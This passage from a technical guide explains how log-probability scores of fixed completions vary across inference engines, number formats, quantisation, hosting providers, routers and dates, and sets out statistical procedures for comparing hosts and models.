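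Scoring fixed completions doesn't require the model to generate a response, so it avoids two settings that have very large effects on scores for generated answers: the limit on response length and the rule for extracting the final answer. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different length limits. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, because almost every response stopped before it reached an answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma then applied three extraction rules to the same set of finished responses, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

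Pape and colleagues measured the log-probability error on matching text, which is their closest result to fixed-completion scoring. For each response, they compared the engine's top-token log-probabilities with the reference's, using only the tokens before the two outputs first differed. The root-mean-square error was below 0.01 nats for most engines. It was systematically higher for the two reasoning models, and a few combinations of model and engine had much larger errors.

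That is reassuring for short completions, but it probably understates the error for text an evaluator wrote. The comparison stops just before the outputs diverge, so it leaves out the position where the engines' results differed enough to produce different tokens. It also includes only top tokens, which are usually probable, and the log-probabilities of improbable tokens are more sensitive to rounding.

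### The same tokens scored by two programs

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on responses it generated itself. Developers normally generate the responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM, which records the log-probability of each token. A separate training program, such as FSDP or DeepSpeed, then scores the same tokens by teacher forcing before it updates the weights. With the same weights, the two programs should produce equal log-probabilities, and the gap between them is called the *training-inference mismatch*.

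*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in BF16. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers" by greedy decoding, so "that" was its most probable token after "states". The training program computed nearly the same log-probabilities for most of the sentence, but its most probable token after "states" was a colon followed by line breaks, with a log-probability of −0.577 (a probability of 0.56). The probability it gave "that" was therefore at most 0.44.

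The paper also tracked the gaps through a training run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap per token was small in every batch, but a few extreme tokens had gaps close to 1 nat. An evaluator who scores a long completion may well encounter one of these tokens, and its gap would affect the score more than hundreds of ordinary gaps.

A simple bound shows how large the underlying error must be. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) treats the mismatch as a small error added to each logit. Suppose that no logit changes by more than ε. A token's own logit then moves by at most ε. So does the logarithm that log-softmax subtracts from it, because each exponential in the sum changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Therefore:

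- the log-probability of one token changes by at most 2ε
- the total of n tokens changes by at most 2nε
- the margin between two one-token answers changes by at most 2ε

A gap of one nat means at least one logit moved by 0.5 or more. For logits between 16 and 32, that is four BF16 steps, so rounding the final logits can't fully explain the gap. Errors must also have built up in earlier layers, as Pape and colleagues found.

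*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* lists three differences between the programs. They add up attention in different orders, they combine operations differently and so round at different points, and inference engines often store the values for earlier tokens with fewer bits. In mixture-of-experts models, a small error can also send a token to different experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mismatch as more severe for these models, so it is less safe to assume that all their logit errors are small.

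Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured how the number format affects the total log-probability of a response. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate 32 responses to each question in two mathematics benchmarks, then used a second program, DeepSpeed, to score the same tokens with the same weights. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and excluded no tokens from sampling, so both programs' scores referred to the same distribution. The gap between the two totals grew with the length of the response in BF16, and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

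This did not show up in accuracy. In a separate test with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, the model scored 50.38% on the AMC23 problems in BF16, 50.60% in FP16 and 51.54% in FP32. Similar benchmark results across formats are therefore poor evidence that the log-probabilities are similar.

Qi and colleagues point out another difference that is hard to avoid. An engine generates tokens one after another, but a training program processes the whole text in parallel. The same difference can occur inside one engine, which may use different kernels for a completion scored during generation and one scored as part of the prompt. Scoring both completions as prompt text is safer.

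### Making two programs agree

Qi and colleagues recommend using FP16 in both programs, which needs only a small change to the code. FP32 inference also made their BF16 training stable, but it was nearly three times slower. FP16 covers a narrower range than BF16, and they acknowledge that values in very large models could fall outside it.

Two deterministic programs can still give the same tokens different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* compared Qwen3-8B in vLLM on four GPUs with the same model in FSDP, where each GPU did the full calculation. Batch-invariant operations made each program's results repeatable, but they reduced the gaps in token probability only slightly because the two programs still added numbers in different orders. The gaps disappeared when both programs used matching kernels that add numbers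 in the same order for any number of GPUs.

The zero-mismatch paper took a similar approach. Its inference engine, VeXact, uses batch-invariant kernels and the same model code as the training program, so their results match to the last bit. This let the researchers test whether the mismatch alone can ruin a training run. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the average reward reached 0.753 with VeXact, while with ordinary vLLM it rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. Training amplifies small errors because each update builds on the last, so an evaluator who only scores text shouldn't expect an effect this large.

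The same research offers a way to separate the effect of software from the effect of new weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use a third score to split the gap exactly:

log p_new − log q_old = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q_old)

As an invented example, suppose a developer gets a score of −41.6 for a completion from the original model on a server, and −40.4 from the fine-tuned model on a local machine that runs different software. The difference of 1.2 nats includes the effects of both fine-tuning and the change of software. If the original model scores −41.9 on the local machine, fine-tuning raised the score by 1.5 nats and the change of software lowered it by 0.3.

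Li and colleagues found that the software part stayed roughly constant during training, while the part due to the weights grew. So when the weights have changed only a little, the software part can be larger. It makes sense to score the original and fine-tuned models on the same engine, even if that means scoring the original again.

### What the returned numbers mean

An engine can return log-probabilities from the plain softmax or from the distribution it uses for sampling, after temperature, penalties and the removal of unlikely tokens. Software documentation often calls the second kind *processed* log-probabilities. For the three-token vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the engine would return these values:

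| Settings | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | −0.14 | −2.14 | −4.14 |
| Only the most probable tokens, up to a combined 0.9 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −∞ |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1, with token 1 already in the text | −0.47 | −1.29 | −2.29 |

A temperature of 0.5 doubles every margin in log-probability between tokens. Discarding unlikely tokens leaves the margin between the first two tokens unchanged but gives the third a probability of zero. Any completion that contains a discarded token then also has a probability of zero.

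A repetition penalty changes scores in a less regular way. The usual method divides a repeated token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive and multiplies it by the penalty if negative. With a penalty of 1.1, a logit of 20 falls to 18.2, so a repeated token loses 1.8 nats relative to a new one. This lowers the score of a reply that echoes the user's words relative to one that doesn't. The effect also depends on the absolute size of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the plain softmax probabilities the same but changes how much the penalty subtracts.

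Li and colleagues recommend that an engine report the distribution it actually sampled from. This is right for reinforcement learning, which requires the probability of each token under that distribution. An evaluator scoring a fixed completion samples nothing and normally wants the plain softmax. The engine's documentation should specify which distribution it reports, but the evaluator can easily check by requesting the same scores at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, then with and without a strong repetition penalty. If the scores change by more than rounding, the engine is applying those settings before computing them. The check has to use the same kind of request as the evaluation, since an engine may treat prompt log-probabilities differently from those of generated tokens.

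Li and colleagues also list retokenisation as a source of mismatch. If one program turns tokens into text and another turns the text back into tokens, the two may score different sequences. Sending token IDs instead of text avoids this.

Prefix caching affects which scores an engine has available. The cache keeps the values that later tokens need for attention, but usually not the logits. Even if the whole context is cached, the engine has to process the last context token again, because that position predicts the first token of the completion. To return log-probabilities for the context too, the engine has to process the whole context again. Prompt log-probabilities can therefore take more computation than expected for a cached context, and a score may change slightly depending on what was in the cache.

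Long contexts can cause a larger error. Every engine has a maximum length, which Pape and colleagues set to 4,096 tokens for their ordinary models. If a request has 4,200 tokens, the software might reject it or silently drop 104 tokens. If it drops them from the beginning, the system message or the first worked example may disappear, and the score will still look normal. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the engine reports catches this truncation.

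Engines and interfaces may also round the values they return. With four decimal places, the error for each token is at most 0.00005 nats, so the total error for a 400-token completion is at most 0.02 nats. Rounding to two decimal places can distort the scores of very predictable text. If each of 400 tokens has a log-probability of −0.004, every value rounds to zero. These errors all have the same sign, so they add up, and the total changes from −1.6 to 0.

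### Quantised weights

*Quantisation* means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take about 203 GB instead of 810 GB. In a simple four-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one scale, and each weight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.80, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.05, the scale is 0.80 / 7, or about 0.114:

| Original weight | 0.80 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
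|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight after conversion back | 0.80 | −0.343 | 0.114 | 0 |

If these weights multiply the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 2, the sum is 0.71 before quantisation and 0.57 after it. Another answer's logit uses different weights and changes by a different amount, so the margin between the two answers changes. This error is the same in every run, so repeating a measurement doesn't reveal it.

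An engine may quantise more than a model's label indicates. Li and colleagues' tests of FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format, used eight bits for the weights, the activations, and the stored values of earlier tokens. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* notes that inference engines often use eight bits for these stored values. An engine could therefore load the original BF16 weights and still compute attention from quantised values.

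Li and colleagues also provide evidence that these errors are more than harmless noise. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, using responses from a quantised copy of the model. Without correction, it reached 26.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% when the responses came from a BF16 copy. A correction based on the quantised copy's log-probabilities raised accuracy to 46.5%. The model was small, the run was short, and the result concerns training rather than evaluation, but it suggests that FP8 scores can differ from BF16 scores in a consistent direction.

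Evaluators often judge a quantised model by whether its accuracy has fallen, which can miss most of the changes in its answers. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a compressed model could have nearly the same accuracy as the original even though many of its answers had changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The flip estimate used for rounding errors helps explain this. If 2% of items have margins within 0.05 nats of a tie, and quantisation moves margins by 0.2 nats on average, about 4% of the choices flip, or 40 in 1,000. If 20 of those become right and 20 become wrong, accuracy stays the same.

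An evaluator who wants to substitute a quantised model for the original should compare the two item by item, measuring the share of choices that changed and the average signed change in the margin. Changes that average close to zero but vary widely are a problem for individual items. A clear average shift in one direction is worse, because it could look like a real preference for one type of completion.

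### How often papers name the engine

Readers often can't find out which engine produced a published result. Pape and colleagues used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose experiments ran open models, out of more than 35,000 from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025. They checked random samples of the model's decisions by hand. Of the 2,257 papers with no link to code, 820 (36%) named the engine. Another 460 linked to a GitHub repository that was deleted, empty or without source code, and 180 of these (39%) named the engine.

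Working code doesn't always show which software and settings produced a score. Of the remaining GitHub repositories, 3,860 listed the software they depend on and 1,778 didn't. Such a list may omit version numbers, and it wouldn't normally show that an engine had applied a repetition penalty by default.

For models that researchers run themselves, Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the engine and its version, the exact model file and its precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, how the chat template was handled, and any relevant optimisations. They also ask for each item's score, so that readers can make paired comparisons. For fixed completions, it would help to add the token IDs, each token's log-probability, and whether the engine had processed the values. Another researcher can then find the first token where two engines' results differ, which a total score or an accuracy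 figure can't show.

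## When scores from different providers can be compared

An evaluator who scores completions through a provider's interface can't choose the inference engine and often can't find out what it is. Each score depends on the weights, the software and the time of the request. Whether two such scores can be compared depends on what is supposed to be the same, since the evaluator may be comparing one set of open weights on two hosts, one endpoint on two dates, or two different models.

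### The same open weights on two hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve them. Two hosts that load the same weights should assign nearly the same log-probabilities to the same token IDs. A shared model name alone is weak evidence that two hosts agree this closely. An evaluator who has confirmed the agreement, within a tolerance that suits the experiment, can compare scores from the two hosts directly.

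Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs only generated text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, samples replies at a temperature of 1, and tests whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution. Long replies almost never match exactly, so the test compares them position by position. Its *Hamming kernel* counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. The distance between the host and the trusted copy is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

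MMD = average matches within the reference + average matches within the host − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose that replies are one token long, that the trusted copy answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, and that the host gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.58, two from the host with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For a faithful host, all three probabilities would be 0.58 and the MMD would be zero. Small samples give a nonzero MMD by chance, so the auditor also computes the MMD between many pairs of samples, both from the trusted copy. The p-value is the share of these MMDs that are at least as large as the host's.

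In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking. It was much worse at telling FP16 weights from full-precision ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, each advertised as serving one of four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from both the full-precision and the FP16 weights, and 11 endpoints (35%) did. Perplexity failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say they shared nothing with the company before publication.

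These results don't directly show whether a host's log-probabilities are correct, because sampled text also depends on the sampler. A host that ignores the requested temperature fails the test even if its log-probabilities are correct. Perplexity's replies were less varied than those of the published weights. A lower temperature would have that effect, but the cause is unknown.

Passing the test doesn't prove that two distributions are equal either. If one host writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another splits evenly between "red bus" and "blue car", each word is equally common at its position for both hosts, so the MMD is zero. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a provider serves the model faithfully, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

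Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence. On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and the gap in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

### Hosts that substitute another model

A host might deliberately serve a cheaper model than it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider four ways of hiding this. The host can serve a quantised copy, send only some requests to the cheaper model, recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model, or withhold information such as log-probabilities. They found that tests based on text had little power to detect quantised copies or partial substitution. Comparing log-probabilities was the strongest check that needed only software, but it was still not accurate enough, because log-probabilities also differ between honest hosts.

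The definition of the MMD explains why partial substitution is hard to detect. If a share q of the requests goes to another model, the average features of the replies move only a fraction q of the way towards that model. The MMD is a squared distance, so

MMD(mixture) = q² × MMD(full substitution)

A host that diverts 20% of its requests to another model produces only 4% of the distance that full substitution would. With log-probabilities, the evaluator may do better by looking at individual scores than at their average. If a completion usually scores about −12.0 and one request in five returns −13.5, the two clusters are easy to see, although the average has moved by only 0.3 nats. For the same reason, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for full substitution with a yes-or-no decision but estimates the share of substituted requests for mixed routing.

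### Routing services

Routing services such as OpenRouter may send successive requests to different hosts. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) measured the effect on a common social science task, labeling the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. Eight open models labeled each sentence 100 times with the temperature set to zero, and OpenRouter spread the requests over 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. The labels were perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

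Requiring 100 identical labels is strict. A sentence whose label changes in only 1% of requests has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing, so the lowest figure doesn't mean that most individual labels were unreliable. But the test can't detect score changes that leave the label the same, and an evaluator who uses the margins would see those changes too.

For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within hosts rather than between them. The choice of host can still matter, because a large difference between hosts can account for very little of the variance. Suppose a model labels a sentence "left" 90% of the time on one host and 70% on another, and each host gets half the requests. The total variance is 0.16, of which 0.15 arises within the hosts and only 0.01, or about 6%, between them, although their rates differ by 20 percentage points.

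Differences between hosts have undermined published research. *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your…*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this happened to a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Arun Jose on illegible reasoning in reasoning models. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, repeated the work and found that hosts differed drastically in the model's ability and the legibility of its reasoning, even when they apparently used the same eight-bit format. Jose agreed that bad inference set-ups had contaminated his results and that some of his conclusions lacked good evidence. Commenters criticised the post's estimate of how many other projects are affected, which relied on an AI system's review, but their criticism doesn't weaken this case.

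Larger samples don't solve the problem, because a router doesn't assign hosts at random. If a host goes offline between Monday's baseline and Tuesday's experiment, the change of host can look like an effect of the experiment. The evaluator should name one host in every request, switch off automatic fallbacks, and alternate between baseline and experimental requests.

Price and the stated number format aren't reliable guides to quality. Llama 3.3 70B was released in BF16, but the most expensive endpoint in the post used FP8, while a cheaper one used BF16. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports surprising differences between hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics test, even when results were averaged over 32 runs.

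Closed models can also behave differently on two hosts. One commenter on the LessWrong post found a prompt that Claude answered correctly every time through Amazon Bedrock but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's own interface. A single prompt is weak evidence of how common such differences are. Outside evaluators don't have the weights, so they can't determine which host is closer to the original model.

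### One endpoint on two dates

Scores from one endpoint on two dates are comparable if the endpoint hasn't changed in between, or has changed too little to matter. The endpoint's name may stay the same while the provider updates the weights, the system prompt or the software. Chauvin and colleagues designed *log-probability tracking* to detect this cheaply. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for one output token, and records the top-k log-probabilities. The auditor repeats this, usually ten times in the laboratory tests, to collect a sample for each date.
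2. For each token that appears in any list, the auditor averages its log-probability on each date.
3. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two dates' averages, over all these tokens.
4. The auditor pools the responses from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and computes S again. After many such splits, the p-value is the share that gave an S at least as large as the real one.

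An invented example with three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the first date | −0.50 | −1.20 | −2.90 |
| Average on the second date | −0.52 | −1.15 | −3.10 |
| Absolute difference | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Here S is 0.27 / 3 = 0.09. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.09 or more, the p-value is 0.003. Step 4 is a *permutation test*, which assumes only that the dates would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. The log-probabilities don't have to be stable. The assumption can fail if the server's load depends on the time of day, so the samples for each date should cover similar hours.

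An arbitrary prompt works because fine-tuning or quantisation usually changes weights throughout the model, which slightly affects almost every prediction. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The test statistic was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' text-based test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $146 with the text-based test.

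They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of which involved open-weight models, but had no ground truth to check them against. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so the figure of 34 out of 37 somewhat overstates the contrast. If all the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints served closed models, closed models had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years and open models had 34 in 31.5, which is still about four times the rate. The average over all endpoints was 0.86 suspected changes a year, so a month-long evaluation has roughly a 7% chance of running into a change.

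Chauvin and colleagues used a threshold rule, not the permutation test, to raise the 37 alarms. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule avoids false alarms, but it misses any change that moves the log-probabilities by less than one nat on average. A shift of half a nat can reverse many close choices between completions, so a lack of alarms is poor evidence that an evaluator's own scores have stayed the same.

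An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. On one endpoint, run by the company Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. A test of the first token can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a stronger tendency to end replies early.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that an auditor can use if an endpoint doesn't return log-probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At a very low temperature T, the share of replies that start with the first of the two is 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)), where d is its lead in log-probability, in nats. At T = 0.01, a change in d from 0 to 0.02 raises the share from 50% to 88%, so a tiny change in the model becomes visible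 in the text. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. The researchers tested the method on 131 endpoints and found enough suitable prompts for most of them in under 1,500 requests.

Some changes affect only part of an endpoint's traffic. The same paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. At the 16% rate, a single check would have had an 84% chance of missing the problem, and 18 independent checks would have had about a 4% chance. But the checks aren't independent if the provider keeps sending one user to the same server.

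### Different models on the same text

Two models usually have different tokenisers, so their mean log-probabilities per token aren't comparable. In this invented example, both models score the same text of 200 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −100 | −110 |
| Tokens | 40 | 50 |
| Mean per token | −2.50 | −2.20 |
| Mean per byte | −0.50 | −0.55 |

Model B has the better mean per token only because its tokeniser cuts the text into more pieces. Model A's total log-probability is higher by 10, so it gives the text a probability e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high. Dividing both totals by the same 200 bytes preserves this order. For a set of texts of different lengths, dividing the sum of the totals by the sum of the bytes gives a combined score. Developers often report the result in bits, which means dividing by 0.693 and dropping the minus sign. Model A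 scores 0.72 bits per byte and model B scores 0.79.

Researchers who train one model on another's token scores face the same problem, but they can't divide by the number of bytes because they need a value for each token. In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) use only tokens that cover exactly the same stretch of text under both tokenisers. They argue that where tokens overlap only partly, there is no unique way to divide one log-probability among several tokens.

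*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) divides a token's score among the other model's overlapping tokens in proportion to the characters they share. If a six-character token scores −3.0 and overlaps two of the other model's tokens by four and two characters, those tokens receive −2.0 and −1.0. This preserves the total, but the division is only a convention. The first four characters may have been hard for the scoring model to predict and the last two easy. An evaluator who needs to locate a difference between two models should therefore compare whole words or sentences at points where both tokenisers have a boundary.

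An evaluator can compare two models' scores per byte to tell which predicts a plain text better if both models are given the same context and scored on the same bytes, with the end-of-text token treated the same way. A small error remains because each score covers only one of the token sequences that spell the text.

### Why chat models are harder to compare

Chat templates break the condition that both models receive the same context. Each model has its own markup, and using one model's template for both would give the other an unfamiliar format. He et al. sensibly rebuild the conversation in each model's own template, but the two scores are then conditioned on different text.

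Post-training also changes which wordings a model is likely to produce. Suppose one chat model answers the question about Australia with "Canberra." and another with "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The completion "Canberra." might score −0.3 under the first and −6.0 under the second, even though both models are equally likely to answer correctly. Dividing by the completion's length in bytes doesn't help, because the difference comes from style. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge a similar risk in their training method, which rewards text that a second model assigns high probability, whether or not the text is correct.

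Three kinds of result can remain comparable when the levels aren't:

- **Rankings.** Whether each model ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" doesn't depend on a penalty that lowers both scores equally. The two completions should have the same form, so that a preference for full sentences affects them alike.
- **Accuracies.** These are counts of correct rankings, so the same condition applies. The evaluator also has to use the same items, scoring rule and format for both models, and the result holds only for that format. Earlier tests of the cloze and lettered formats favoured different models.
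- **Contrasts within a model.** If the evaluator makes the same change to the context for both models, the direction of each model's shift is comparable, since standing preferences largely cancel.

The direction of a contrast is more comparable across models than its size. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, both models rank every pair of tokens the same way, but the first model's margins and shifts are twice as large in nats. Post-training can make a model more or less confident in roughly this way. Safer measures to compare are the share of items that shift in the predicted direction and each model's average shift divided by the spread of its own margins.

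### A procedure for comparing two hosts

The following steps are for comparing scores from the same open weights on hosts A and B, but most of them also work for one endpoint on two dates.

1. Fix the token IDs, sending IDs instead of text where the host allows it, and leave out any item for which the returned IDs differ.
2. Find the noise floor, which is the spread of scores when one endpoint scores the same completion repeatedly. Score a few dozen completions at least ten times each, at different hours, and alternate between the hosts.
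3. Score *anchor items* on reference weights. These are completions that the evaluator scores on both hosts and also on a local or rented machine with the published weights. They should cover the lengths and probabilities found in the main experiment.
4. Set an equivalence margin before looking at the results. This is the largest difference between the hosts that wouldn't affect the conclusion.
5. Compare the hosts item by item, and report the average signed difference, its spread, and the share of choices that changed.
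6. Report the serving stack for each host as fully as the provider allows.

Scoring a completion repeatedly on each host makes it possible to tell a real difference between hosts from noise. Suppose the completion's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 nats on host A and 0.04 on host B. With ten scores from each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √((0.03² + 0.04²) / 10), or about 0.016 nats. A difference of 0.2 nats is clearly too large to be noise.

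Anchor items help to identify which host is wrong. If a completion scores −41.15 with the reference weights, −41.20 on host A and −40.60 on host B, host B is more likely to have changed something. The reference score also has rounding errors, so it helps to run the reference weights with two engines or number formats and measure how much scores can differ when the weights are the same. Anchors should look like ordinary requests, since a host could recognise a public benchmark. For a closed model, the evaluator has no reference weights and can only compare new scores with older ones from the same endpoint.

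The evaluator can set the equivalence margin from the earlier estimate of the fraction of choices that flip, f(0) × E|d|. If the density of items at a tie, f(0), is 0.2 per nat and the evaluator can accept 1% of choices changing, then E|d|, the average absolute change in the score difference between completions, must be below 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 nats.

A non-significant difference isn't enough to show equivalence, since a small sample can fail to detect a large difference. To show at the 5% level that the average signed difference is small enough, the evaluator needs its whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the equivalence margin. If the margin is ±0.05 nats, an interval from −0.01 to 0.04 meets this requirement. An interval from −0.10 to 0.14 extends beyond the margin even though it contains zero, so the evaluator would need more items. The average absolute difference needs its own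 check, because large positive and negative differences can cancel in the signed average.

### A worked paired test

Suppose hosts A and B both score the same 1,000 multiple-choice items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 670 | 30 |
| A wrong | 22 | 278 |

Host A gets 70.0% and host B gets 69.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. The 948 items on which both are right or both are wrong can't contribute to the gap, so the test uses only the other 52. If neither host had an advantage, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

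χ² = (30 − 22)² / (30 + 22) = 64 / 52 = 1.23

The p-value is about 0.27, so a gap at least this large would occur in about a quarter of such experiments by chance. An exact binomial test gives about 0.33. Neither result is evidence that one host is more accurate.

The hosts haven't been shown to be equally accurate either. The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 2.0 points, which would show equivalence if the evaluator had set a margin of 3 points, but not if the margin were 1 point. Pairing makes the interval much narrower. The standard error of the gap is 0.7 points with pairing and would be about 2.1 if each host had answered a different set of 1,000 questions.

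McNemar's test also doesn't show whether the hosts return the same scores. It checks only whether the changes favour one side, so 500 changes in each direction would give a p-value of 1. To judge the 52 changes, the evaluator needs to know how many items change between repeated runs on the same host. If two runs on host A differ in correctness on only 6 items, 52 is far more than normal variation, and the hosts probably differ systematically in a way that leaves accuracy about the same. Comparing the margins would show this more clearly, since most score differences are too small to change an answer.

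### What to report

Pape and colleagues recommend that papers report different details depending on how much of the stack the researchers control. For a managed service, a paper should give the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every request parameter, and any revision name or *system fingerprint*, a code in the response that lets users notice changes to the server. For a router, it should also give the routing policy, the host and model that answered each request, and whether the router could retry or switch hosts. If researchers can't fix the route and the revision, they should describe the results as time-dependent. Higton and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw responses.

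For fixed completions, readers also need the noise floor, the anchor results, the equivalence margin, and the rule for tokens missing from a top-k list. With these details, the evaluator can make the following claims:

| Comparison | Evidence needed | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same open weights, two hosts | matching token IDs, noise floors, anchors on reference weights, differences within the equivalence margin | the hosts' scores agree to within the stated margin on these kinds of items |
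| One endpoint, two dates | the same completions scored repeatedly on both dates, with the usual variation known | the scores changed by a stated amount, or by less than the margin, from an unknown cause |
| Different models, plain text | same context and bytes, same treatment of the end token, totals divided by bytes | one model predicts this text better |
| Different chat models, rankings or accuracy | same items, format and scoring rule, each model's own template, a paired test | one model picks the right option more often in this format |
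| Different chat models, contrasts | the same change of context, with each model compared only with itself | the models shift in the same or opposite directions |
| Different chat models, raw score levels | none that separates content from style and template | only that each model gives this exact text the stated probability in its own template |
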